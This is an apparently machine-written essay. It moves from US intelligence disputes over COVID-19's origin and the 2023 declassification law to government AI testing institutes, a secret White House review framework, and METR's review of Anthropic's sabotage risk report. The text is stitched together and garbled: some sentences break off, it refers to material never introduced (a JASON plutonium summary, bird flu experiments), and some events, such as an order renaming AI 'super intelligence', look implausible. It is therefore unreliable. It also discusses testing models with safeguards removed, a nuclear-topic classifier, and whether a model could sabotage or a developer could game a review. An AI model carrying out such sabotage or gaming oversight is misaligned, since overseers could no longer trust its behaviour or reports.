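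The working group's final five-day session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026 with a video message in which UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that AI could greatly increase the threat from biological weapons (Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Chief Warns AI Boosting Biological Weapons Threat* (2026)). If delegates adopt the report, it will go to a conference of all the treaty's members in 2027. The new group could then begin discussing verification, but foreign experts would still have no right to visit NBACC.

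## Secret intelligence on the origin of COVID-19 and the 2023 declassification law

In March 2023 the US Congress, with no votes against, ordered the government to declassify everything it held on possible links between the COVID-19 pandemic and the Wuhan Institute of Virology, a Chinese laboratory that studied bat coronaviruses. Critics of a secret review usually ask for better reviewers rather than for the release of the evidence.

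By 2023, American intelligence agencies had disagreed for almost two years about whether the first human infection came from an animal or a laboratory accident. They had published their conclusions but little of the evidence, so the declassification law is a fair test of what outsiders gain when a legislature tries to make the holder of secret files release them.

### How the agencies reached their judgments

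On 26 May 2021 President Biden gave the agencies 90 days to report on the question. Two of them leaned towards one explanation and one towards the other, he said, each with low or moderate confidence, and most thought they had too little information to choose. His remarks appear in a press digest that ODNI (2026) later released with other internal records. (ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies.)

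Agencies usually express which explanation they favor with words such as "most likely", and use a confidence level to describe how good the basis for that judgment is. An agency can think an animal origin more likely and still have low confidence in that judgment because its evidence is thin.

ODNI's National Intelligence Council ran the 90-day study. In July 2021 its staff held back their outline of the paper to avoid influencing the agencies' internal discussions, according to emails from ODNI (2026). They planned to collect each agency's position at a meeting on 23 July, with one or two people from each, and then write a draft. Outside reviewers would read the draft between 9 and 13 August, and the president would get the final paper later that month.

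The agencies did not have to agree. The public summary that August presented their differing positions side by side, and ODNI did the same in 2023.

| Date | Animal origin more likely | Laboratory incident more likely | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021, public summary of the 90-day study | The council and four unnamed agencies, low confidence | One unnamed agency, moderate confidence | The other agencies |
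| June 2023, report under the new law | The council and four unnamed agencies, no confidence level given | The FBI and the Energy Department, no confidence level given | The CIA and one unnamed agency |
| June 2026, ODNI press release | None mentioned | ODNI itself, which treats a laboratory leak as fact | None mentioned |

The unnamed agency that favoured a laboratory incident in 2021 was evidently the FBI, because members of Congress asked that September why the FBI had reached a different conclusion from the other agencies. The Energy Department must therefore have come to the same view as the FBI in the next two years.

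The 2023 report named more agencies than the 2021 summary but left out all confidence levels. Readers could learn that the Energy Department thought a laboratory incident most likely, but not how confident the department was or whether the FBI's confidence was still moderate.

The 2026 entry is weaker evidence than the other two. Its source, the ODNI press release *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*, gives neither a confidence level nor a list of the agencies that agreed.

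### Why agencies with the same files disagreed

In September 2021, members of the House Intelligence Committee suspected that the split arose because someone was withholding evidence. They asked officials whether the FBI had information it hadn't shared, and one member asked whether the FBI had been an equal and honest partner. The officials said it had been, according to an email that one of them wrote that afternoon, which ODNI (2026) declassified.

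In its report under the new law, ODNI (2023) said the agencies differed largely because of how they weighed secret intelligence against published science and how they treated the gaps in both. The report's evidence on illnesses at the Wuhan institute shows how this could happen. Several researchers there fell ill in the autumn of 2019, and some of their symptoms were consistent with COVID-19. But the symptoms also fitted colds or allergies, and tests or diagnoses confirmed that some of the researchers had other illnesses. ODNI concluded that this evidence neither supported nor refuted either explanation. An analyst with other reasons to suspect the laboratory might give the illnesses more weight.

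A clearer example comes from September 2020, when an analyst and a scientist disagreed about a publicly available paper and needed no secret information to do so. The paper, co-written by Li-Meng Yan, a virologist who had left Hong Kong, claimed that a laboratory had manipulated the virus. A State Department analyst, who had already reviewed a version with two virologists, told colleagues that the paper was nonsense. Later the same day, a scientist at the Energy Department's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory wrote that some of the science looked credible "at first blush" and deserved scrutiny.

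The number of agencies on each side is therefore a poor guide to which origin is more likely. The five bodies that favour an animal origin and the two that favour a laboratory incident read much the same reports, so their judgements are not independent. ODNI wrote that the FBI and the Energy Department favoured a laboratory incident "for different reasons", but did not publish the reasons. The two agencies' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems if each doubts the other's argument, and stronger if both arguments are good.

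Access to secret briefings did not always clear this up. An official who helped to brief House staff in June 2023 wrote that the Energy Department and the FBI had not explained their assessments particularly well, and that this was true of most such briefings. The official worked with the National Intelligence Council, which favoured the other explanation, so the criticism may be a little unfair to the two agencies.

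Confidence levels also confused people who heard them explained in person. The official who briefed the House committee in 2021 reported in an email that nobody seemed to understand what "low confidence" meant, even after several explanations. The email then repeated the explanation, but ODNI redacted that part when it released the email in 2026.

### An undecided agency

An agency might be undecided because everyone in it is unsure, or because it is split between two camps that are each fairly sure of opposite explanations. The CIA's position in 2023 was that both explanations of the virus's origin relied on significant assumptions or faced conflicting reporting, which sounds like general uncertainty rather than a split.

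Others described something closer to two camps. A congressional staffer told officials in 2023 that two-thirds of the CIA favoured a laboratory leak and that the remaining analysts were holding them back. The CIA's briefer had never heard this. Morgan Muir, a senior ODNI official, wrote that everyone knew about a division "that can't be bridged", but reported never having heard percentages.

In May 2026 James Erdman, a CIA operations officer who had worked on an ODNI investigation of the pandemic's origin, testified to the Senate under subpoena. He said that CIA analysts had concluded several times that a laboratory origin was most likely, and that intelligence leaders had altered the analysts' findings, according to U.S. Right to Know's *CIA whistleblower alleges COVID lab-leak findings were suppressed by agency*. U.S. Right to Know is a nonprofit newsroom and research group that campaigns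 for the disclosure of records about the pandemic's origin.

According to The Washington Times (2026), Erdman said the CIA was considering calling the pandemic a laboratory leak as early as 12 August 2021, but had changed course five days later and would not say why. Managers may have overruled the analysts for bad reasons, or somebody may have found a weakness in the draft just before the deadline. Readers cannot tell which happened from a public label of "undecided", but the analysts' drafts and the managers' comments would help.

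The CIA called the testimony "dishonest political theater masquerading as a congressional hearing". Erdman acknowledged that he had found no explicit evidence of a coordinated cover-up.

### Scientists brought in, and scientists left out

Government scientists had written about a possible laboratory origin a year before the 90-day study. On 27 May 2020 a Livermore group that supports intelligence work finished a classified report on whether the Wuhan institute could have created and accidentally released such a virus. U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab’s conditions were ripe for* a potential release describes the argument. The group identified four necessary conditions:

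- access to a virus closely related to the one that causes COVID-19
- a system for modifying coronaviruses
- experiments with the human receptor that the virus attaches to
- safety failures or accidents in coronavirus research

The Livermore analysts judged that all the conditions necessary for an accident were present in mid-to-late 2019. That made an accident possible, but they did not say that one had happened. They gave equal weight to three scenarios: natural emergence, the escape of a natural virus from a laboratory, and the escape of a modified one. Two of the three involve a laboratory, so the weight was not split evenly between a laboratory and an animal, which a reader who saw only the word "undecided" would not know.

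ODNI's 2023 report is hard to reconcile with the first condition. It said the agencies had no indication that the institute's collection included the pandemic virus or a close progenitor (defined as more than 99% similar). The closest virus it described there was 96.2% similar, too distant to be a direct ancestor. Livermore may have used "closely related" more loosely, or the agencies may have learned more by 2023. Outsiders can't easily tell, because large parts of the Livermore report are still redacted.

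Erdman testified that a May 2020 report by an Energy Department laboratory, apparently this one, was absent from the agencies' public assessments that year and appeared only in a classified annex in 2021. U.S. Right to Know makes a similar complaint about the handling of a 2020 genetic analysis by scientists at the Defense Intelligence Agency's medical intelligence centre, which became public through a lawsuit. The scientists found it plausible that an engineered virus had escaped from the institute, but ODNI did not mention their analysis in the 2021 public summary.

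The annex suggests that officials had considered the Livermore report, although the summary left it out. Anyone relying on the summary would not have known that government scientists had made a detailed case for taking seriously the possibility that the virus had been modified.

CNN reported in May 2021 that Biden's team had shut down a closely held State Department inquiry, begun late in the Trump administration, because of concerns about the quality of its work. CNN described the inquiry as an effort to prove that the virus came from a Chinese laboratory. People who had worked on it told The Hill that they had meant to analyse research and intelligence that strengthened the laboratory theory, and to reveal more about how a leak could have happened. Even by their account, the inquiry was built around one explanation. That is a reason for other scientists to test its work, but it doesn't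 show that the work was bad.

The 90-day study also had difficulty choosing outsiders to consult. Anthony Fauci's institute, which had paid for the bird flu experiments, had funded coronavirus research in Wuhan through an American nonprofit, with almost $600,000 going to the Wuhan institute over several years. In July 2021 Fauci recommended several scientists for the agencies to consult. One official asked whether it was right to take a policymaker's suggestions, given the strong views people had already expressed. Another replied that Fauci was an expert in this case, not a policymaker, and "knows better than most" who the real coronavirus specialists were.

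Five days later, officials were choosing people to review the draft. Fauci's name came up most often, but one official ruled him out because he was a potential reader of the finished paper and many people would see a conflict of interest. The same official thought James Clapper, a former director of national intelligence, was too politically "hot". Another official suggested a disease investigator who, as far as the official knew, had taken no public position on COVID-19.

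Ruling Fauci out as a reviewer was sensible. But someone with a stake in the answer can also influence a review by recommending experts, and officials seem to have worried less about that. The emails don't show how many experts the agencies consulted because Fauci suggested them.

Members of the House Intelligence Committee, who were cleared to hear the secret assessment, wanted the full list of outside experts who had advised on it so they could check for bias. At the briefing on 23 September 2021, officials refused to name the experts, citing a policy of protecting sources. Ten Republicans wrote to Biden that consultants were not spies, and that ODNI staff had admitted no law prevented them from giving the names. At least one Democrat also thought the refusal made the agencies look bad. The committee could have received the names in confidence, though experts may speak more frankly if they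 know nobody will name them afterwards.

### What the law ordered, and what ODNI delivered

The Senate unanimously passed an earlier declassification bill in May 2021. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, sponsored the 2023 bill that became law. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent on 1 March 2023 and the House passed it 419 to 0 on 10 March, with 16 members not voting, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential's *Biden signs bipartisan COVID origins bill*. Biden signed it on 20 March.

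U.S. Congress' *COVID-19 Origin Act of 2023* (2023) gave the director of national intelligence 90 days to declassify "any and all information" on potential links between the Wuhan institute and the pandemic. The director also had to send Congress an unclassified report containing all of this information, with only the redactions the director judged necessary to protect sources and methods. The act was unusually specific about the details it required.

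| What the Act ordered | What ODNI's June 2023 report contained |
|---|---|
| All information on potential links | A newly written summary, with further material in a classified annex |
| The institute's work with or for the Chinese army | A general account of shared research on vaccines, viruses and biosecurity |
| Its coronavirus research before the outbreak | The most detailed part, covering its virus collection, genetic engineering and safety practices |
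| The name of each researcher who fell ill in autumn 2019 | No names |
| Each one's symptoms and the date they began | A range of symptoms for the group, and no date more exact than "Fall 2019" |
| Each one's role, and any involvement with coronavirus research | A statement that some had studied animal respiratory viruses, and that the agencies could not confirm whether any had handled live viruses before falling ill |
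| Whether each one visited a hospital while ill | No indication that anyone was hospitalised with symptoms consistent with COVID-19; one may have been, for a non-respiratory condition |
| Anything else a researcher did that suggested serious illness | Nothing about individuals |

ODNI released the report on Friday 23 June, five days after the deadline. About half of its ten pages were a cover, a contents list and a glossary. The Washington Times (2023) reported that it contained no conclusive evidence tying the virus to the laboratory.

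ODNI fell furthest short of the Act's requirements on the sick researchers. U.S. Right to Know's *Report shows U.S. intelligence on the Wuhan Institute of Virology is thin* criticised ODNI for declining to name them or describe their symptoms. ODNI did describe the symptoms in general terms, but Congress had asked for each researcher's symptoms. Congress had also asked who visited a hospital, but ODNI reported on who had been hospitalised, which is a narrower category.

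Some of this may have been justified. A name and an exact date might reveal that an American agency had read a particular medical record or message, and the Act allowed redactions to prevent that. But ODNI did not say, item by item, whether it was withholding a detail or had never known it. Readers therefore could not tell whether the agencies had names and symptoms that someone could examine, or whether years of argument about the sick researchers had rested on very little. ODNI could have marked each item "withheld" or "not known", though for some items even that might have exposed a source.

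ODNI made this worse by writing a new paper and moving the rest into a classified annex, so readers can't see how much it left out. A redacted original would at least have shown them where something was missing. METR's right to disclose Anthropic's redactions does the same for its readers. ODNI said the annex was consistent with its public assessments, but this is again ODNI's own judgment of evidence it keeps secret.

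Biden had also claimed a wider exception than the one in the Act. In *Statement on Signing the COVID-19 Origin Act of 2023*, Biden (2023) promised to share as much as possible, consistent with a constitutional authority to withhold information that would harm national security. Such information could include much more than sources and methods. The Act provided no outside reviewer to decide whether a redaction was necessary and no penalty for redacting too much, so the holder of the intelligence judged its own compliance.

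The public still learned some useful things from the report. As of January 2019, researchers at the institute were experimenting with SARS-like coronaviruses at biosafety level 2, the second lowest of four, despite warnings that this was dangerous. Chinese security officials investigated the institute in early 2020 and took blood samples from its staff. ODNI also stated that the agencies had no direct evidence of a specific research accident that could have caused the pandemic. That statement is useful because it is definite enough for later evidence to contradict.

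### More files in 2026

Hawley argued in May 2026 that the Biden administration had broken the law. His office's *Whistleblower Testifies That Biden Admin Violated Hawley Law to Declassify Lab Leak Information* (2026) reports Erdman's testimony that the government had thousands of pages on the subject but "decided to write a different paper". The table above supports much of the complaint. It is hard to see how a short summary could be "any and all information" unless the agencies had almost nothing on the sick researchers.

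Hawley was less convincing when he called the report's conclusions false. He asked Erdman whether it was true that there was no evidence of any research-related incident, and Erdman said it was not. But ODNI had written only that it had no *direct* evidence of a *specific* incident, which could be true even if there was circumstantial evidence.

Congress had already tried again with a defence law, passed in December 2025, that gave ODNI and the agencies 180 days to review and release more intelligence on the institute's research, its funding and China's obstruction of investigations. On 18 June 2026, two days after that deadline, Tulsi Gabbard, the outgoing director of national intelligence, released nearly 400 pages without specifically citing the law. ODNI's *Document Index* (2026) lists 67 items, including the Livermore report and many internal emails, but also published scientific papers,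 a campaign group's press release and a news digest.

In the accompanying press release, ODNI accused Fauci of manipulating intelligence assessments to hide a laboratory leak. This time readers could compare the accusation with documents, and U.S. Right to Know found that the documents supported a more limited account. Fauci had talked to intelligence officials, pointed them to a paper he considered a clear sign of natural origin, and suggested scientists to consult. But officials had considered asking him to review their draft and decided against it. In March 2020, well before the study, one analyst had told colleagues to set a very high threshold for blaming laboratory manipulation but insisted that they investigate it thoroughly.

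The emails don't clear Fauci, since ODNI chose which ones to release and others may be more damaging. ODNI also blanked out the names of the scientists he recommended, which is odd in a release meant to expose his influence. Readers therefore can't check whether those scientists shared his views or had a stake in the answer, which is what the committee had wanted to find out in 2021.

ODNI has said it cannot release more records. Kamb (2026) reports in *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records* that Erdman, who has since retired, disputes this and says intelligence reports on the subject were still readable after redaction. An independent reader with a clearance could test that claim by comparing the originals with the redacted versions, but neither declassification law seems to have produced such a reader.

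### Evidence outside American files

Even a complete release might not have settled the question. The U.S. Intelligence Community wrote in the declassified version of its 2021 assessment that its agencies and scientists around the world lacked clinical samples and a full picture of the earliest COVID-19 cases. Information linking those cases to a particular place or job might change the agencies' view, but getting it would probably require China's cooperation.

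China had not been cooperative. A *Wall Street Journal* editorial that officials passed around in July 2021 said that a World Health Organization team had visited Wuhan that year and received little useful information. China refused when the organisation's director-general called for an audit of the city's laboratories.

Some of the missing evidence concerns the sick researchers whose names Congress demanded. American agencies believe that the Wuhan institute keeps blood samples and health records for all its laboratory staff. The institute's officials told the World Health Organization that every staff sample had tested negative for antibodies to the virus. An outside laboratory could check this claim if it had the samples, but they are in China, where an American declassification order has no force.

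## Government institutes that test AI models before release

Officials who want to examine an unreleased AI model have mostly had to ask the company that built it for access, because the company holds the model. Similarly, American agencies could not make the Wuhan institute hand over its blood samples.

Two government bodies do much of the testing of AI models before release. The American one is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department, and the British one is the AI Security Institute (AISI). Both were originally called AI Safety Institutes. The American body became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. It was recently renamed CAISSI because President Trump ordered the executive branch in September 2026 to replace the term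 "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the Commerce Department.

### How a test works

CAISI's agreements with developers are voluntary. It announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The announcement did not name those models or describe any results.

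Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. The public version will usually refuse to help someone break into a network, so a tester with only that version can't easily tell whether the model lacks the ability or is just refusing. Without the refusals, the tester can measure how much help a criminal would get by bypassing the safeguards. The danger of the finished product also depends on how hard the safeguards are to defeat, which needs a separate test.

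CAISI concentrates on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes CAISI's job as leading unclassified evaluations, but the May agreements also support testing in classified settings. Officials have a practical reason to want classified testing too, since a good test question about a weapon may itself be secret. Specialists from other agencies can join the tests and give feedback through the TRAINS taskforce, whose founding members included the Defense and Energy departments, the National Security Agency and NIH.

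The developer receives the results and decides how to respond. In September 2025 OpenAI said that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. A company has good reason to fix flaws like these, but much less reason to welcome a finding that its model is too good at hacking to release, because there may be no quick fix and a delay could be expensive.

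In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested two models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published the results. The American institute reported that o1 solved 45% of 40 publicly available hacking exercises, compared with 35% for the best older model it tested. These scores are far out of date, but anyone with access to o1 could have checked them by running the same exercises.

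### A nuclear secret turned into a filter

Anthropic wants Claude to explain reactors and medical isotopes but not to help anyone build a nuclear weapon. To draw that line well, Anthropic needs to know which details would help a bomb-maker, and the government keeps many of those details classified.

NNSA, the US agency responsible for the country's nuclear warheads, began testing Claude for nuclear risks in 2024. Anthropic described the results in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* (August 2025). NNSA's experts drew up a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. The list was sensitive but not classified, so Anthropic's engineers could use it to build a classifier, an AI program that labels conversations as worrying or harmless. They then ran the classifier on real conversations with Claude.

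Before that, Anthropic had tried the classifier on a few hundred artificial prompts. It caught 94.8% of the harmful ones and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%.

The classifier's overall accuracy of 96.2% depends on the mix of prompts. If a share *h* of them were harmful, and its only errors were the 5.2% of harmful prompts it missed, its accuracy was 1 − 0.052*h*. Setting that equal to 0.962 gives an *h* of about 0.73, so nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful. Real users almost never ask for help with a bomb. If one conversation in 100,000 is harmful and the classifier wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000, it will raise about 100 false alarms for every real case. The perfect score on harmless prompts doesn't rule out an error rate that low, because a test with only about a hundred harmless prompts could easily miss it.

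When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier wrongly flagged some people who were only discussing the news. Anthropic needed a second check that looked at the flagged conversations together to identify these false alarms. The classifier also caught harmful prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who had not been told about it.

NNSA passed on its judgment about what is dangerous without handing over weapon designs, and Anthropic planned to share the approach with other companies. The 96% accuracy figure measures only how well the classifier matched the labels on the test prompts. If NNSA left a dangerous topic off its list, the classifier could miss that topic and still get the same score. Outsiders can't check for such gaps because the list is not public.

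### CAISI's public reports stop

Amrith Ramkumar's *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* (*Wall Street Journal*, 9 June 2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out a new executive order. CAISI could still test models and share the results inside government. The officials were reportedly worried that criminals or terrorists could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Later accounts of the restrictions draw on this article, which Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises.

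The story has held up fairly well, although its sources were anonymous. A White House spokeswoman told the *Journal* only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. On 26 June, Ted Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to ask Cairncross and the president's science adviser to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, said that CAISI had stopped publishing.

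CAISI still publishes some of its work. Its website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that came out a week after the *Journal*'s story. In late November CAISI also asked for public comment on a draft about evaluation methods, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). But it seems to have stopped publishing findings about American models, which are the ones American companies are asking people to trust.

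CAISI is also in a weak position to resist pressure. Its annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of the British institute's. One CAISI director was hired and fired within days in April. The next, Chris Fall, left after three months, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*, and NIST's director is filling in. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear officials will soften findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring CAISI more money and attention. Both could happen, and without published reports it would be hard to tell whether officials were softening their findings.

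### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the new executive order on AI and cybersecurity, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June 2026. According to Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order*, the administration had pulled an earlier version after technology executives had already gathered at the White House for the signing.

The order had two main parts, both due by 1 August. One was the classified test of hacking ability, which officials use to decide which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". The other was a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before a wider release. An earlier draft had reportedly allowed 90 days.

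The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) run the classified testing. The Commerce Department, where CAISI sits, is only consulted. According to the *Journal*'s sources, some officials believed that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The NSA has deep expertise in hacking, but the Brennan Center points out that the administration has cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials.

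According to Budd's letter, the NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with AI developers and researchers. A developer could therefore hand over its model without learning everything the government found.

Keeping the test questions secret is reasonable, because developers who knew them could train a model to do well or badly on them, and some of the tasks might teach attackers something. The reason for also keeping the threshold secret is less clear, and a company that doesn't know the threshold can't tell whether its next model will cross it.

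### Who has read the framework

The White House said on 3 August that its AI framework was finished. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the tests and thresholds were classified, and that the White House would not publish the framework even though it was unclassified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

The next day more than ten companies, including those three, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, sent representatives to the White House to go over the framework. *White House Summons AI Giants to Closed-Door Meeting* (Gao, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that only the companies that attended would learn the details. It also reports that officials told them that, for now, the framework would not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

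More than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House in September to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports their argument that secrecy helps the biggest laboratories, because they have seen the rules and most smaller and open-source developers have not. The exemption for open-weight models weakens this argument somewhat, since a developer that releases only such models has no rules to follow yet. But the exemption doesn't help a small company with a closed model, or anyone who wants to know whether it will last.

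Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, objects that the government set up the system without legislation and now chooses which companies may release products and which customers may have them. Allen's organisation, Protect Democracy, is suing the government over the framework, so this is one party's view. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues more generally that people should not have to accept the results of such powerful technology on faith in institutions rather than on evidence they can verify.

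The framework could be useful to the public without containing any hacking secrets, because people could judge a good deal from procedural details such as whether a company can appeal and how long officials have to reach a decision. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

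### The lawsuit over the records

Protect Democracy requested the framework and related records under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August. On 1 September, it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, and the Commerce and Treasury departments. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the executive branch has been deciding which models companies may release, when, and to whom, "almost entirely in secret".

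The government first responded within two weeks, releasing 132 pages, nearly all of them blanked out, that revealed little beyond the names of two officials who had taken part in the discussions (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The two sides reached an agreement in September, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. But on 30 October the government declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

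The government did have to supply an index describing each record it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) sets out what the index lists:

| Record | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI laboratories which "trusted partners" could have a model before its release, June to September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

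Exemption 1 covers national security secrets, and Exemption 3 covers information that another law protects, in this case a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information. Exemption 4 protects confidential business information, and the government says it drew up the lists of trusted partners from the laboratories' confidential customer lists. Exemption 5 covers internal advice, legal advice and presidential communications. NNSA used it to blank out JASON's plutonium summary.

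The business reason is plausible for the 28 messages, because a customer list is valuable to a competitor. The government's case for withholding the framework looks weaker. Exemption 1 applies only to information that officials have properly classified, and in August the framework was reportedly unclassified. Perhaps that report was wrong, or officials classified the document later, which the rules permit under certain conditions even after someone has requested it. The government also wrote in its letter that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". If the danger is that serious, it is odd that officials went over the framework with more than ten companies, unless everyone present had a clearance.

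Exemption 5 also fits poorly. Courts have generally not let agencies use its protection for internal advice to hide rules they have adopted and are applying. The government may instead be relying on the broader protection for presidential communications.

The index still revealed that the framework is seven pages long, and its date supports the White House's statement that it was finished on time. The 28 messages show that by 25 June, more than a month before the framework existed, officials were telling laboratories which partners could have early access. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

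### What the British institute still publishes

On 1 December 2026, AISI instead published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which testers can safely practise attacks. AISI hardened this one and did not deliberately plant any way in. The two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every run that finished, and did original security research along the way. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

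AISI also reported the limits of the test. The models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. Readers can use these details to dispute the result, since a company with a good security team might do much better than the simulated one, and the models might have found the test harder without the extra access. AISI concluded that the results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber risk.

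None of this explains how to carry out the attack, though the report still creates some hazard by publicizing that the models can do it, and cheaply. But the British government has just published a finding about how well two of the strongest American models can hack, so it is hard to argue that American officials must classify every such finding. They could reply that their own tests contain more sensitive material, but that would only justify withholding some details, not hiding that a result exists.

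AISI's openness depends on companies sending it models. On 9 September, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to AISI. People in Britain feared that Washington alone would end up reviewing frontier models. The article included no explanation from the company. The same day, Anthropic promised another institute, which had reviewed cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI, "wide-ranging access", so it was not refusing all outside review.

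One possible explanation is that the secret American framework discourages or forbids companies from sharing unreleased models with other governments, which is one of Conner's open questions. Anthropic may have had little choice if so, but otherwise the decision was its own. Publishing the seven-page framework might settle the question.

Relations between AISI and Anthropic don't seem to have broken down. On 3 December a British minister told Parliament that AISI "maintains strong relationships" with developers, including Anthropic, and still tests the most capable models before release (UK Parliament, *USA: Anthropic*, 2026). The minister was answering a question about other matters and did not say whether AISI ever received the model Anthropic had held back.

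### What a finding can do when testing is voluntary

Executive Order 14409 gives testers no power to block a release. But according to an analysis on Mondaq, participation in testing is likely to be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that refuses risks damage to its reputation and closer attention from national security officials.

Events in June support this. Less than two weeks after Trump signed the order, the government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds. Anthropic said it would disable both for all customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). About two and a half weeks later, the government moved to lift the controls (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*). At the end of June, OpenAI limited the first release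 of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners at the government's request. Officials approved the partners one by one (Gao).

Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Yicai that this amounts to a "soft compliance system". She argued that once the White House decides a model is a security risk, the company cannot realistically refuse.

The government can therefore act on an alarming finding, but outsiders can't tell whether it had one in June. Five Democratic senators asked the White House to explain the basis for the controls on Anthropic's models and its standards for assessing models in general. The controls may have followed a worrying test, but they may also have been a mistake or part of a quarrel with the company. Earlier in the year, the administration had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to agree that the Pentagon could use its technology for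 any lawful purpose. No direct evidence shows that the quarrel explains the controls, but even a short published finding would have made that suspicion easier to dismiss.

Secrecy of this kind could also affect what the testers see. A company that thinks a bad result might force its product off the market has a reason to supply a weaker version of the model, or to supply it late. It will probably still take part, since it may think refusing would be worse, but it could do no more than it has to. Testers who depend on the company's goodwill have little power to make it do more.

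Senator Mark Warner has proposed replacing voluntary access with a mandatory NSA review backed by penalties, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). Anthropic also wants mandatory testing and supports giving the government power to block dangerous models, Gao reports. Anthropic can consistently hold this position while turning down AISI, because a legal duty would also bind its competitors. But an American law would not help the British institute get models, because the institute has no power to demand them and still relies on what companies agree to send.

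## Private evaluators working inside AI companies

A government tester with a copy of an AI model can find out whether the model can break into a network. But finding out how much work the model already does inside the company that built it, and how much sooner its successor will arrive as a result, requires reading the company's records and questioning its staff. METR, the nonprofit that assessed research acceleration at Anthropic, has been doing more and more of this work since 2025.

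### From reading drafts to a desk in the office

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, posed very little risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), agreed that the risk was low.

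METR read the redacted and unredacted versions of the report, an internal critique by an Anthropic team, and sample data from tests of the models' behaviour. It interviewed key employees and asked whether anyone had blown the whistle about the report. It also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions it expected its conclusion to depend on. METR published the questions but couldn't publish the answers.

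The review improved the report. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant problems, while the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, largely because Anthropic had revised its report in the meantime. The main remaining disagreement was whether Opus 4 could be reasoning "instinctively" towards bad ends without Anthropic's tests detecting it. METR thought this unlikely to matter in a model with such limited abilities.

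METR also said that its practices at the time would not hold up against a developer that was trying to game the review. This was a fair admission, because nearly everything METR knew about the models' training came from Anthropic's documents and employees. If someone had filled in the checklist dishonestly, METR would probably have had no way to tell.

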